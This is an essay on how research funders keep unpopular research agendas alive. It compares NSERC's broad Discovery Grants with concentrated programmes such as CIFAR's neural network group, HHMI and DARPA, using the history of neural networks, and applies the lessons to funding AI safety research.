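# Broad base funding or concentrated bets: how to keep out-of-favour research alive, and what that means for AI safety

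## What is being compared

Agencies, charities and companies that pay for research have to choose among lines of work long before anyone knows which will succeed. They rely on expert opinion, which can be wrong for a long time. Artificial neural networks, the technique behind most of today's AI systems, were an unfashionable area of computer science for years. A small number of people were paid to keep working on them during that time.

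Funders have two common ways of keeping out-of-favour research going. They can give small, steady grants to a large share of researchers and let them work on what they like, as Canada does with its Discovery Grants. Or they can choose a few groups and back them for years, as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) did with neural networks.

The choice matters for any young field whose funding might shrink, including AI safety. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act on aims their makers didn't intend. Its experts disagree about which lines of work are worth pursuing. Some try to work out what happens inside a model, some look for mathematical guarantees about its behaviour, and others build ways to contain a model that nobody can fully trust. Spending on AI is rising in late 2026, so a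 fall in safety funding is hypothetical, but it is easier to plan for one before it happens.

### Four terms

A **research agenda** is a line of work that has its own central question, methods and people and can continue over many projects. Neural network research is one. Its question was whether a machine could learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, and that question outlasted any single grant or application. Bell Labs' use of neural networks to read handwritten ZIP codes in the 1980s was one project within the agenda.

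A **minority agenda** is one that most experts in its field think unpromising, so few people work on it and few funders want to support it. The label depends on the date, since neural networks were a minority agenda in 2003 but not by 2016. It does not imply that the minority is right. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival of neural networks from the University of Toronto, tells Do (2025), in *The long game of AI*, that people who want to do important basic research should look for places where they think everyone else is doing it wrong. Hinton turned out to be right, but artificial life, a 1990s effort to study evolution through self-copying programs, also had gifted advocates and fizzled as a unified discipline. Most minority agendas are probably unpopular for good reasons. The case for keeping some of them going is that experts cannot reliably identify the exceptions in advance, and that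 an abandoned agenda is slow to rebuild once its people have moved on.

**Base funding** means small, renewable grants to a large share of qualified researchers, who choose their own topics. For example, an agency might give 1,000 biologists $30,000 a year each and ask only that they do competent biology. A **concentrated bet** gives a few selected groups or one theme much more money or time than their peers get. For example, a foundation might spend the same $30 million a year on 30 laboratories that all study one theory of ageing.

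The same researcher can receive both kinds of funding. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), which runs the Discovery Grants, says it supported Hinton from 1986 to 2017, and CIFAR (2024) counts him as part of its community from 1987. His career therefore cannot settle the comparison unless we examine what each source of money did for him.

### How neural networks fell from favour

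A neural network is a computer program loosely modelled on the brain. It consists of many simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are set by training on labelled examples, such as a photograph that a person has tagged "sunset", rather than by hand. For each example, the program computes an output, compares it with the label, and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many examples, the network can, if training goes well, label sunsets that were not in the training set. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. In symbolic AI, the rival tradition, programmers wrote facts and rules into the machine directly. Its main commercial product was the expert system, which applied such rules to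 a specialist's task.

Most researchers gave up on neural networks because training them looked hopeless. Yoshua Bengio, one of the few who carried on, explains the worry in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*. A network's error is like the height of a landscape in which each location is one possible setting of the weights, and training moves downhill. If the landscape is a single bowl (a convex problem), training ends at the lowest point. A neural network's landscape has many hollows, called local minima, and many researchers believed that training would get stuck in a bad one. Networks of more than two or three layers often failed to train, which seemed to confirm this belief. The method also needed more computing power and more labelled data than most people had. Meanwhile, support vector machines, a mathematically tidier technique whose training problem really is a single bowl,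 offered ambitious students a respectable alternative. Bengio reports that the fear of local minima proved largely mistaken for big networks, where most hollows are almost as low as the lowest. But that finding dates from about 2015, so a sceptic in 2000 had decent grounds for doubt.

Accounts differ on when neural networks fell out of favour. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that by the 1990s neither symbolic AI nor neural networks was academically fashionable. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, describes neural networks as new and exciting to computer scientists of the mid-1990s. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* is probably the most reliable source, because Simard, Steinkraus and Platt were working in the field when they wrote it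 in 2003. It describes neural networks as extremely popular in the early 1990s and out of favour for the five years before it was written, which dates the decline to about 1998. MIT News gives a similar date, the first decade of the new century.

The end of this period is also hard to date. People often treat 2006 as the turning point, because Bengio and his colleagues trained deeper networks that year by building them up one layer at a time, but opinion took longer to change. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a former Princeton graduate student recalls that an AI course in autumn 2008 left him with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. General acceptance came after 2012, when a network from Hinton's group beat every other entry in a major image recognition contest by a wide margin.

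Simard and his co-authors report that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title went with a lower chance of acceptance, while mentioning support vector machines went with a higher one. This correlation does not prove prejudice, since the neural network papers may have been weaker. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, though, Simard and his colleagues' network had an error rate of 0.4 per cent, the lowest they knew of, against 0.6 per cent for the best support vector machine in their comparison. Part of that lead came from a new way of generating distorted training images. With the simpler distortions used for the support vector machine, their network also scored 0.6 per cent. So neural networks were at least level with the fashionable method on this task during the years when most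 of the field had lost interest in them.

This episode overlaps with, but is distinct from, an "AI winter", a period when funding for AI research and interest in it drop sharply after inflated hopes. The clearest case began in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed. Grants became harder to get, which cut openings for graduate students and postdocs, and by the count in Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Haigh found no sign that established professors left in large numbers. A slump in a field can also help a minority agenda if it discredits the dominant one. Neural networks gained ground in the first years of that winter because researchers who had lost faith in hand-written rules were willing to try other things.

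### Five choices inside "broad" and "concentrated"

Broad funding and concentrated funding each combine five separate choices, though people argue about them as if each were a single policy. These choices are usually made together, but they don't have to be.

| Choice | Usual in base funding | Usual in a concentrated bet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | A large share of qualified researchers | A few groups |
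| Size of grant | Small | Large next to what peers get |
| Length | A fixed term, open to renewal | Many years, or a strong expectation of them |
| Who selects | A panel of peers | A programme head, a donor or a small committee |
| Topic | The researcher's own | The programme's, at least in outline |

The number of recipients affects how likely anyone pursuing a minority agenda is to get money at all. Grant size determines whether that person can do anything with it, and grant length determines how soon the group must face sceptics again. The selector (the panel, programme head, donor or lottery that decides who gets funded) determines whose doubts count. A prescribed topic can exclude an agenda before anyone reads the application, or guarantee it a place.

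The five choices can be made independently. A lottery could give twenty people large ten-year grants and prescribe nothing, while a peer panel could give hundreds of people small grants and require them all to work on batteries. Any explanation of how breadth or a bold bet rescued a research agenda is therefore incomplete without the specific choice that made the difference. For example, if neural networks survived because one programme head had unusual judgement, a second programme with the same budget but a conventional committee would not have repeated the result.

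A funder with a yearly budget *B* that gives each recipient *g* a year can support *N* = *B*/*g* recipients. The $30 million from the earlier examples would fund 1,000 grants of $30,000 or 30 grants of $1 million. If each grant runs for *L* years and the funder staggers the start dates, about *N*/*L* places open each year for newcomers and renewals. With 1,000 grants, that is 200 places a year if grants last five years and 100 if they last ten.

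Two kinds of programme are hard to classify. The first gives small sums to a few hand-picked people. NSERC's Geoffrey Hinton Prizes, for early-career researchers who apply AI inventively in the natural sciences and engineering, come close to this. NSERC awards up to three a year, each worth $100,000, for a maximum of $300,000 in annual prize money. The selection is narrow and the funder sets the theme, but the total is tiny. Whether such a programme counts as a concentrated bet depends on what recipients get relative to their peers. If a modest sum frees someone from half of their teaching for five years while colleagues get no such relief, the programme is a concentrated bet because it gives that person much more time for research. If the money only tops up an ordinary grant, the programme is neither a bet nor base funding. It would also do little to protect a minority agenda, whose researchers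 would have to win over a selective funder and would then receive too little to sustain their work.

A large fund that gives long, generous grants to many people fits neither definition, because its grants are not small and its recipients are not few. The funder has enough money to avoid trading the number of recipients against the size of their grants, and most minority agendas would do well under it provided that recipients chose their own topics. If the budget halved, the funder would have to drop half of the recipients, halve their grants, or do some of both, and so choose which kind of programme to run.

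### Three kinds of downturn

A downturn is a lasting fall in a field's funding or prestige. It can happen in three ways, which threaten different people.

In a **general cut**, all research budgets fall together, for instance because a government is short of money. No agenda loses standing relative to the others, but small groups may fall below their minimum viable scale, the smallest yearly budget on which a group can still make progress.

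In a **fall from fashion**, a field's total budget holds steady while opinion turns against one line of research. This happened to neural networks around 2000, when machine learning kept growing but its money and conference slots went to other methods. A larger total budget would have done little for neural network researchers as long as the people choosing grants and papers shared the prevailing view.

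The **loss of a main funder** is a different case, because everyone else may regard the field as highly as before. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had given the leading AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. In the early 1970s it began to demand military results and cut back its academic support. Popular histories call the following years the first AI winter, but Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of the main American association's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest and does not show how many members had research money, but the growth fits the view that DARPA's cuts hurt a few large laboratories while most of the field had other sources of funding.

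When a field loses esteem, it can also lose funding. In 1973 the British government's research council published a pessimistic survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. The government, a main funder of the field, soon ended its support for AI in most universities.

### What counts as alive

An agenda is alive if at least one competent group is still working on it and training successors. The bar is deliberately low, so the agenda does not have to be growing, well funded or right.

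"Competent" means that outside specialists would accept the group's results as sound even if they thought the direction a waste of time. The digit-reading results of 2003 meet that standard. Training matters because researchers retire, and much of what they know about making a method work is never published. Simard and colleagues observed that outsiders thought neural networks needed "arcane black magic" to train. Keeping a subject on the syllabus, as Princeton still did with neural networks in 2008, is not enough, because lectures don't produce people who can do the research. A direction that continues under a new name still counts as alive. After the expert system crash, companies went on automating decisions with written rules and called the result business logic.

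By this test, neural networks stayed alive throughout. Communications of the ACM lists groups under Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun at New York University, Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. The weak point was recruitment. Bengio recalls in Scientific American that in the mid-2000s it was hard to publish, and hard even to persuade graduate students to work in the area. Company laboratories were a partial substitute for university groups. Bell Labs, where Bengio had been a postdoctoral researcher, put neural networks into commercial cheque readers in 1996. But companies do not normally award doctorates, so an agenda that survives only in industry still depends on universities to train new researchers, and universities may have stopped teaching the subject.

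## How Canada's Discovery Grants spread money over many researchers

Discovery Grants are small, renewable and common. In 2026, according to NSERC's *Minister Joly announces over $630 million federal investment in Canadian research*, $546.4 million went to 2,312 researchers (all sums in this section are in Canadian dollars). That comes to about $236,000 each, or $47,000 a year if every grant runs for five years. In the 2025 round, 2,125 of 3,375 applicants (63 per cent) succeeded (NSERC, 2025). By comparison, Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, put the success rate at the US National Science Foundation at 23 per cent in 2010, with much larger grants for the winners.

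### From application to money

According to the University of Guelph's *Discovery Grants*, applicants must hold a university post in which they do independent research and are allowed to supervise students' research. Tenured and tenure-track professors qualify. People on contracts do too, and in August 2025 NSERC dropped its requirement that their contracts run for at least three years. The research must be in natural science or engineering, excluding health, and nobody may hold more than one Discovery Grant at a time.

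NSERC's *Discovery Grants program (individual)* sets out a two-step application. In the current round, researchers had until 4 August 2026 to file a notice of intent, and those who did have until 2 November to file the full application. NSERC announces results in April. The notice contains a summary of the planned research, a list of topics and the names of five possible outside reviewers. NSERC uses it to start looking for reviewers and to decide which evaluation group will assess the application, though applicants suggest one. Each group is a panel of Canadian and foreign researchers who cover one broad area, such as physics.

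A couple of these rules could help someone with unpopular views. Applicants can ask NSERC to keep particular people away from their application, though NSERC can refuse. NSERC also treats "long-standing scientific or personal differences" with the applicant as a possible conflict of interest for an outside reviewer. Rules like these could have helped a neural network researcher in 2000 against a known opponent, but not against a whole panel that had no personal quarrel with the researcher and thought the field was finished.

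The full application includes a five-page proposal, a five-year budget, a plan for training students and a description of up to five contributions from the past six years. The evaluation group then judges the excellence of the researcher, the merit of the proposal and the applicant's record and plans in training people. It rates each on the six-level scale in NSERC's *Discovery Grants Merit Indicators*: Exceptional, Outstanding, Very Strong, Strong, Moderate or Insufficient. Several of the ratings are explicitly comparative. For example, a researcher rated Very Strong has a record superior to others', and one rated Outstanding has a far superior record.

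The three ratings together place the application in a quality bin, and the bin and the applicant's career stage determine the grant. Applicants in higher bins get more, and those below a cut-off get nothing. The smallest of these grants in 2025 were $31,000 to $32,000 a year. NSERC usually sets a lower cut-off for early-career researchers, who have had little time to train anyone, and gives the successful ones an extra $12,500 in their first year. It also has a separate award of $22,000 a year for two years for researchers at small universities who deserve support but miss the cut-off. It offered this award to 47 people in 2025.

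The cost of research has had little influence on the size of a Discovery Grant, except that applicants can't receive more than they request in their budget. Fortin and Currie quote NSERC's reviewing manual for 2012–13, which told panels to expect "normal costs" from most applicants.

Grant holders may not reapply until the last year of their current grant, so a group has to persuade sceptical reviewers about once every five years. The University of Guelph advises researchers with unspent money to consider a one-year extension, which would stretch the interval to six. In 2025, 69 per cent of researchers renewing for the first time succeeded, as did 81 per cent of those who had renewed before. The rate was 57 per cent for early-career applicants and 38 per cent for established researchers without a grant.

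At these rates, a researcher who wins a first grant and has average odds at each of three renewals has roughly a 45 per cent chance (0.69 × 0.81 × 0.81) of twenty unbroken years of funding. The chance is presumably lower for a minority agenda, because a panel that doubts the topic will probably rate its researchers below average. Anyone who loses funding then faces the 38 per cent success rate when reapplying.

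### Funding a programme instead of a project

NSERC calls a Discovery Grant a "grant in aid" of research, because it is meant to help with the costs of a research programme, not to cover them all. The programme needs goals that reach beyond the five years of the grant, so a single short project does not qualify. Researchers can spend the money on students, equipment, travel and other running costs. They can also hold grants from most other funders, as long as each grant pays for different expenses.

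The most useful rule for a minority agenda is that recipients don't have to do the research they proposed. They can take up new interests without asking permission, as long as they stay within natural science and engineering and follow the spending rules. For example, a researcher might win a grant to read X-rays with support vector machines, then come to suspect that a neural network would do it better. A Discovery Grant lets them switch, whereas a typical project grant would require them to ask the funder's permission or apply again. Researchers who keep working on their original topic are protected too, because if it goes out of fashion in the second year of a grant, the panel can't react until the fifth.

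Renewal limits this freedom because the next application must report progress under the last grant, and the panel considers how much other researchers use the applicant's work. Few people use results from a minority agenda, almost by definition. But the panel also has to give credit for originality, and it judges training partly by where former students end up, whatever their field. An out-of-favour researcher whose students do well can therefore score decently on one of the three criteria even if the panel thinks the topic is hopeless.

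Individual Discovery Grants are modest. NSERC's *Evaluating and Improving Deep Neural Networks* (2017) records $155,000 over five years, or $31,000 a year, for Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto, who wanted to train networks faster and find better tests for networks that generate images. NSERC's *Deep learning with limited data* (2017) records $130,000 over five years, or $26,000 a year, for Thomas Trappenberg at Dalhousie University, who worked on training networks from few examples. Both grants were ordinary in size. NSERC's *2017 Competition Statistics* (2017) gives an average of $25,409 a year for early-career researchers and $34,948 for established ones. Neural networks were in fashion by then, so these grants don't show how NSERC treats researchers in out-of-favour fields.

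A grant of that size probably pays for one or two graduate students and some travel, but it does not buy much computing. It therefore supports research that mainly needs students' time much better than research that needs expensive equipment. Grosse wrote in his proposal that training could take weeks on expensive hardware, and he planned to extend his methods to clusters of processors. Researchers may spend a Discovery Grant on equipment of any price, but the main route for items between $7,001 and $250,000 is a separate NSERC competition, in which 191 of 715 applicants (27 per cent) succeeded in 2025.

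### Who pays the professor

NSERC does not let applicants budget for faculty salaries, which the university pays. The grant adds nothing for overheads either (Guelph lists the rate for indirect costs as zero).

A professor's salary is a large hidden subsidy for research. If a professor earns $150,000 and spends 40 per cent of their time on research, the university is putting $60,000 a year into that research, more than the average Discovery Grant. Tenure also makes the salary the steadiest part of the funding. Tenured professors who lose their grants lose the means to pay students, but they keep their jobs, library access and some time to think.

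Tenure alone can keep a competent person working on an unpopular idea for decades, at least if the work is cheap, but it can't pay that person's students. A research agenda needs successors to survive, so a grant of $26,000 a year can make a real difference by helping to fund those students.

The subsidy also means that NSERC chooses only among researchers whom university departments have already hired. If no Canadian department will hire anyone who works on a given agenda, even a generous grant competition can't support it.

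The system would probably not work in countries where researchers' salaries depend on grants, because $30,000 a year would cover only a few months' wages. Observational Epidemiology's *Only in Canada* (2009), a blog post, argues that a proposal to give every applicant the same amount seems to make sense only in Canada. The post cites the country's high success rates, low overheads and lack of "soft-money" positions, in which researchers must raise their own salaries from grants.

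### The 2009 reform

Before 2009, the best predictor of the size of a researcher's next grant was the size of the last one. NSERC's *2009 Competition Statistics* (2009) shows that in 2008 most renewed grants were within about 10 per cent of their previous size. After outside reviews of the programme, NSERC adopted a two-step process in which reviewers rate the application and the rating then determines the size of the grant. Research Money's *Latest competition shows that NSERC's Discovery Grants program holding firm* (2012) reports that a year later NSERC also reorganised its 28 selection committees into 12.

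The success rate fell immediately, from 71.3 per cent in 2008 to 63.8 per cent in 2009, while the average grant rose from $29,818 to $34,311. The budget per application rose only slightly, from $20,988 to $21,395, so NSERC paid for the larger grants mainly by refusing more people. The number of established researchers who failed to renew their grants rose from about 240 to 396. NSERC gave some of those who did well far larger increases than before.

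NSERC intended this. Fortin and Currie quote its stated aim of letting high performers "quickly increase their grant levels based on superior scientific merit". In Research Money's *Success rates down as NSERC announces results of overhauled DGP competition* (2009), Isabelle Blain, the NSERC vice-president in charge of research grants, defends the ratings by saying they give NSERC confidence that it is supporting strong research. NSERC's *Discovery Grants competition results* includes praise from university leaders and others, including Peter Nicholson of the Council of Canadian Academies, who expected the changes to "raise the bar". A funder's own website is unlikely to feature objections, but the argument for the changes has some force. If grants barely change at renewal, a researcher who starts with a small grant and turns out to be brilliant will still have a small one years later, while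 someone who has run out of ideas keeps a large one.

Mathematicians were among the critics of the reform. Research Money's *Success rates continue downward spiral with latest NSERC Discovery Grants competition* (2010) reports that mathematicians' success rate fell from 77 per cent in 2008 to 64 per cent in 2009 and 62 per cent in 2010. Their liaison committee wrote to demand more money for NSERC and the other federal research councils, which would have eased the problem without undoing the reform. Fortin and Currie object to the reform's direction because their data support giving many small grants rather than a few big ones.

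The old system's inertia probably helped minority agendas more than its critics acknowledged. A researcher whose field fell out of fashion could expect roughly the same grant as before, because the panel started from an earlier panel's judgement, made when the field was more popular. Under the new rules, each panel rates the researcher afresh against that year's other applicants. Success rates had been especially high in computing, where between 72 and 86 per cent of applicants succeeded each year in the 2005 to 2008 competitions, with average grants of about $23,000 to $26,000. Those years overlap with the period when Bengio found it hard to publish on neural networks or to recruit students. The statistics don't separate out neural network researchers, who may have done worse than other computer scientists. In 2009 the success rate for computing dropped to 69.9 per cent, a smaller fall than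 in mathematics.

Success rates have moved up and down since the reform without any clear trend:

| Competition | Success rate, early-career | Success rate, established | Average yearly grant, early-career | Average yearly grant, established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 58.5% | 64.5% | $24,417 | $35,292 |
| 2013 | 60% | 59% | $27,438 | $34,323 |
| 2017 | 69% | 66% | $25,409 | $34,948 |
| 2025 | 57% | 65% | $38,110 | $49,728 |

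The overall success rate was almost exactly the same in 2025 as in 2009. The average grant was 37 per cent larger, but Canadian consumer prices rose by at least as much over those years, so it bought no more research. Discovery Grants still count as base funding after the reform, since most applicants get one, but they are now less equal, and less predictable for the people who hold them.

### Would equal shares be cheaper?

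Richard Gordon, who worked in radiology at the University of Manitoba, and Bryan Poulin, who worked in business administration at Lakehead University, wanted NSERC to approve every application instead. They argued in a letter that the agency already approved about 70 per cent of applications and could readily approve the rest, which would free basic research from peer review altogether (Gordon and Poulin, 2009).

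They backed this up with a calculation in the journal *Accountability in Research*, which Maclean's quoted in *Workfare for scientists cheaper and more productive*. By their estimate, preparing an application and having reviewers reject it cost $40,000 in 2007, while the average grant was $30,000. They concluded that the government could give every qualified applicant an average grant for the same money. Universities and journals would maintain quality, because they already judge researchers when they hire, promote and publish them.

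They were right that review takes a lot of labour. In 2025 NSERC used more than 8,200 committee members and outside reviewers to handle some 7,100 applications across its grant and scholarship programmes. But their figures don't support their conclusion. Much of the $40,000 is presumably the time of professors whose salaries the universities pay, as Maclean's hints when it separates the applicants' costs from NSERC's. Abolishing review would usefully free some weeks of those professors' time, but it would not give NSERC any cash to hand out. The $40,000 also covers a single application, while a successful applicant receives about $30,000 in each of five years, so the fair comparison is between $40,000 and $150,000.

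A harsher reply in the same journal later that year put the cost of review at less than 5 per cent of the proposed baseline grant and accused Gordon and Poulin of overestimating the ratio by a factor of 26. Part of the dispute is over how much work an application takes, and the reply pointed out that only five pages of an application describe the research plan. Even if the reply's estimate is several times too low, the savings from ending review would not cover grants for the applicants who are now rejected. NSERC turned down 28.7 per cent of applicants in 2008, and giving each of them an average grant would have raised the total cost of grants by about 40 per cent.

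To give every applicant an equal share of a fixed budget, a funder has to make the grants smaller. In 2009, NSERC had enough money to give $21,395 to each application. In 2025, the winners received just under $100 million a year in total. Split equally among all 3,375 applicants, that would have been about $29,600 a year each, slightly less than the smallest award NSERC made that year. The shares would be even smaller if guaranteed money attracted people who don't apply now.

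Spreading money over many researchers could leave each with too little to be useful. Krist Vaesen and Joel Katzav examined this worry in a 2017 paper, which works out what an equal split of competitive government grants would give each researcher in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that in all three countries researchers could, on average, keep as many doctoral students and postdocs as they had and still have money for travel and equipment, with a moderate amount in the UK and a considerable one in the other two. That is encouraging for equal shares in general, but they divided all the government money that each country awards through competition, whereas Discovery Grants are a single programme. Large laboratories would also have to let people go, which an average doesn't show.

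In Canada, splitting the money equally in 2025 would have taken about $17,000 a year from the average grant holder and given $29,600 to each of the 1,250 applicants the panels rejected. A minority research agenda would gain if its researchers were mostly among those rejected, already had university posts, and could do worthwhile work with that amount.

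## How CIFAR and similar programmes back a few groups

NSERC judges researchers one at a time and lets them choose their own topics, whereas CIFAR chooses a question and builds a group around it. CIFAR is a non-profit organisation that opened in 1982. It has no laboratories, so its members stay at their universities and meet a few times a year. ISED (2017), the federal innovation department that pays part of CIFAR's costs, counted 14 research programmes with about 400 researchers in total. Sums in this section are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.

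### How a theme becomes a programme

CIFAR's Board of Directors, which includes business people as well as researchers, approves each programme. The president appoints and chairs a Research Council of senior academics, who advise on which programmes to approve and renew. A programme runs for at least five years. A panel of outside researchers then reviews it, and CIFAR can renew it for five more. There seems to be no limit on renewals, as the programme on quantum materials has run since 1987.

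CIFAR picks the reviewers, which could matter a great deal to a minority agenda. An NSERC evaluation group covers a whole discipline, so a neural network researcher in 2003 faced a panel from a field that had lost interest in neural networks. CIFAR could ask neuroscientists or psychologists, who had no stake in the rivalry between neural networks and support vector machines.

According to a Government of Canada evaluation, CIFAR's federal grant supported the organisation as a whole and was not directed to specific programmes. CIFAR could therefore choose how to spend the money, and did not have to persuade a minister that neural networks were a good idea.

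Many CIFAR programmes do end, so a place at CIFAR is less permanent than the word "institute" suggests. Spending figures in a later evaluation (ISED, 2022) show that six of the 14 programmes that spent money in 2016 had stopped or nearly stopped by 2021. Some of them may have run their course rather than failed a review.

CIFAR support is much harder to get than a Discovery Grant. In 2014 CIFAR invited researchers worldwide to propose new programmes, received nearly 300 letters of intent from 28 countries and launched four programmes, according to its *It’s only impossible until it’s not*. That is about one in 75, while 63 per cent of applicants for Discovery Grants succeeded in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because a letter of intent takes less work than a full application and each programme supports a couple of dozen people, but the odds are still too low for anyone with an unpopular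 idea to plan a career around them.

### CIFAR's two programmes on AI

CIFAR's leaders chose the theme of its first programme themselves. In 1982 the Research Council discussed a programme on neuroscience, vision and robotics, and a year later CIFAR launched Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society. Its first donors included a wine company and an aerospace company. CIFAR says that over the next decade the programme's researchers made significant contributions to computer vision and to knowledge representation, the branch of symbolic AI that puts facts into a form a machine can reason with.

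Hinton joined in 1987, when he moved to Canada. He told CIFAR that he came partly because it offered him a fellowship, which let him do research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. The programme helped a neural network researcher, but it was a bet on AI in general, and neural networks were one of several approaches.

CIFAR closed the programme in the mid-1990s, after supporting its members for a decade while their field was fairly popular. It did not start its next programme on AI until 2004. Neural networks were out of favour for most of that gap, when the members most needed support.

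According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, Hinton approached CIFAR in the early 2000s with the idea for the 2004 programme. Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes for approval, met about 15 of the people involved at a hotel in Vancouver. Silverman was a physician, not a computer scientist, and most computer scientists at the time thought the plan was crazy. He later recalled that the room went quiet when Hinton spoke. He liked the size of the question and the group's willingness to risk their reputations on it.

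Hinton, Bengio, the computer vision researcher David Fleet and others then proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP). CIFAR reports that its stated aim was to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use the findings to build machines that learn in similar ways. That description probably helped, because a council drawn from every part of a university might have had little interest in a better way to train neural networks, but most academics would think it important to understand how the brain sees. The proposers seem to have meant it, because the group included neuroscientists, biologists, physicists and psychologists as well as computer scientists and engineers.

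Wired's *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) describes NCAP as an invite-only group. Researchers could not apply to join it as they could apply for a Discovery Grant. Besides Bengio and LeCun, the early members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, along with Canada-based researchers such as Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. Hinton led the programme for ten years.

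CIFAR's page for NCAP, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. Only the 2008 renewal fell in the years when neural networks were unpopular. By 2014 Hinton's group had won the image recognition contest, and there was little reason to refuse renewal. NCAP therefore had to get past sceptics twice, at the start and four years later. A professor with a Discovery Grant would have faced a panel about as often, so what set CIFAR apart was who did the judging rather than the length of its terms.

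### What members received

CIFAR gives the members of a programme some research money and pays for them to meet each other and outside guests, typically two or three times a year. It also awards "catalyst" grants for joint projects that are too risky for most other funders. In recent years these grants have been worth up to $50,000 each, and CIFAR awarded 161 of them, totalling $7.7 million, over the five years that ISED examined in 2022.

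The granting councils, including NSERC, paid for most of the research. ISED found that CIFAR's money mainly supports bringing researchers together, while the councils cover salaries and equipment. Of 58 Canadian-based members who answered its survey, 51 also had council funding. CIFAR's design depends on council funding because a group that meets three times a year still needs someone to pay its graduate students.

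Hinton's fellowship of 1987 seems to have given him time for research. NCAP's support did more to connect researchers with each other and recruit new ones. In 2005 it held its first summer school in Toronto, a week of intensive teaching for 28 students chosen by competition. Hinton had run a similar school at the University of California at San Diego. NCAP's school came at a useful time, because Bengio was struggling to interest graduate students in neural networks. Twenty-eight students a year is a lot for a field with only a handful of serious groups. The school still runs, and CIFAR counts more than 2,700 alumni.

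### What NCAP cost

Some accounts say that CIFAR gave NCAP about $10 million over ten years, and others say $10 million a year. The evidence supports the lower figure, about $1 million a year. It appears in a press account that drew on an interview with Silverman, who persuaded CIFAR to spend the money.

Federal figures also show the programme spending far less than $10 million a year. In ISED's breakdown, it spent $796,000 in 2016 and between $743,000 and $1.25 million in each of the next four years. These sums exclude shared support costs, but adding a proportional share would raise the 2016 total to only about $1.04 million. All of CIFAR's research programmes together, including support, spent at most $16.1 million in any of these years, so a programme spending $10 million would have accounted for most of the total.

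The breakdown begins in 2016, so it does not cover NCAP's first decade. But CIFAR is unlikely to have spent ten times as much on neural networks when they were unpopular as it did once they were popular. It also could not easily have afforded to, since the federal government gave it $119 million between 1987 and 2017, an average of about $4 million a year for the whole organisation.

A million dollars a year is not much when divided among a couple of dozen people. In 2016 CIFAR spent about $10.5 million on its 14 programmes before support costs, or roughly $26,000 for each of its 400 or so researchers, including what it spent on meetings. That is about the size of a Discovery Grant. NCAP was a concentrated bet because it chose a theme and a few people and gave them money on top of what their peers could get, not because it gave a few laboratories enormous budgets.

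### Backing a person or a goal

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical research, does give its scientists large budgets. It selects individual scientists and employs them, though they keep their laboratories at universities. It expects them to spend at least three-quarters of their time on research. In its 2024 competition it offered each new investigator about US$11 million over seven years. One investigator gets more in a year than all of NCAP did, even after adjusting for inflation.

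HHMI funds people rather than projects, so investigators can follow an idea that their colleagues dislike, or abandon one that has stopped working, without asking permission. They have most of a decade before they are reviewed, though an unfavourable review can end the appointment. But HHMI relies on eminent scientists to judge candidates by their past work, so a person whose field has never thought much of that work will struggle to be selected. The design therefore protects an established scientist who takes up an unpopular idea much better than a young one who has never worked on anything else. HHMI is funded by an endowment, so a cut in government spending would not affect it directly, but a long fall in the value of its investments could.

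DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, starts from a goal. It hires programme managers, usually for three to five years. A manager proposes something DARPA ought to make possible, such as automatic speech translation, and gets the agency's leaders to approve it. The manager then invites bids, chooses contractors and checks their progress against milestones. Contractors who fall behind can lose their funding.

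A single manager who believes in an idea can therefore fund it when most experts would not. This protection is strong but short-lived, because the manager's successor may have other interests and new leaders can change the agency's priorities, as the big AI laboratories found in the 1970s. Milestones also make it hard to fund an agenda that is many years from working. In 2004 Hinton and his colleagues could have promised to study how to train networks with many layers, but not a date by which those networks would beat all other methods, and CIFAR did not require one.

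### The case for concentration

People who favour concentrated bets usually rely on some combination of three claims: research needs a critical mass, isolated researchers need a community, and somebody has to be free to ignore the consensus. NCAP supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

**Critical mass** is the idea that a group below a certain size gets almost nothing done. Suppose an experiment costs at least $200,000 a year to run. A funder with $1 million can support five groups, or it can give 50 groups $20,000 each and get no experiments. Spreading the money is wasteful if the research works this way.

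The argument is valid, but the threshold varies widely between fields, and it applies to a group's total income, not to any one grant. A mathematician may need little beyond a salary and a few students. A neural network researcher in 2004 had a university salary, probably a grant for students, and computers that were cheap by the standards of experimental science. NCAP added about as much per person as another small grant. Its example doesn't support the claim that a minority agenda needs a few very large laboratories. The claim is more plausible for agendas that need expensive equipment, where a fund like HHMI's might be the only way to pay for any work.

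Critical mass can also refer to people, which is the case for **community**. Researchers whose colleagues think they are wasting their time have few people who can spot a mistake in their work, suggest a fix or send them a good student. If there are 15 of them in 12 universities, bringing them together may help more than giving each of them another assistant. In ISED's survey of members across all of CIFAR's programmes, 24 per cent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR, and most of the others said it would have suffered. Only 30 per cent of those approached responded, and members have a reason to speak well of CIFAR, so the true effect is probably smaller.

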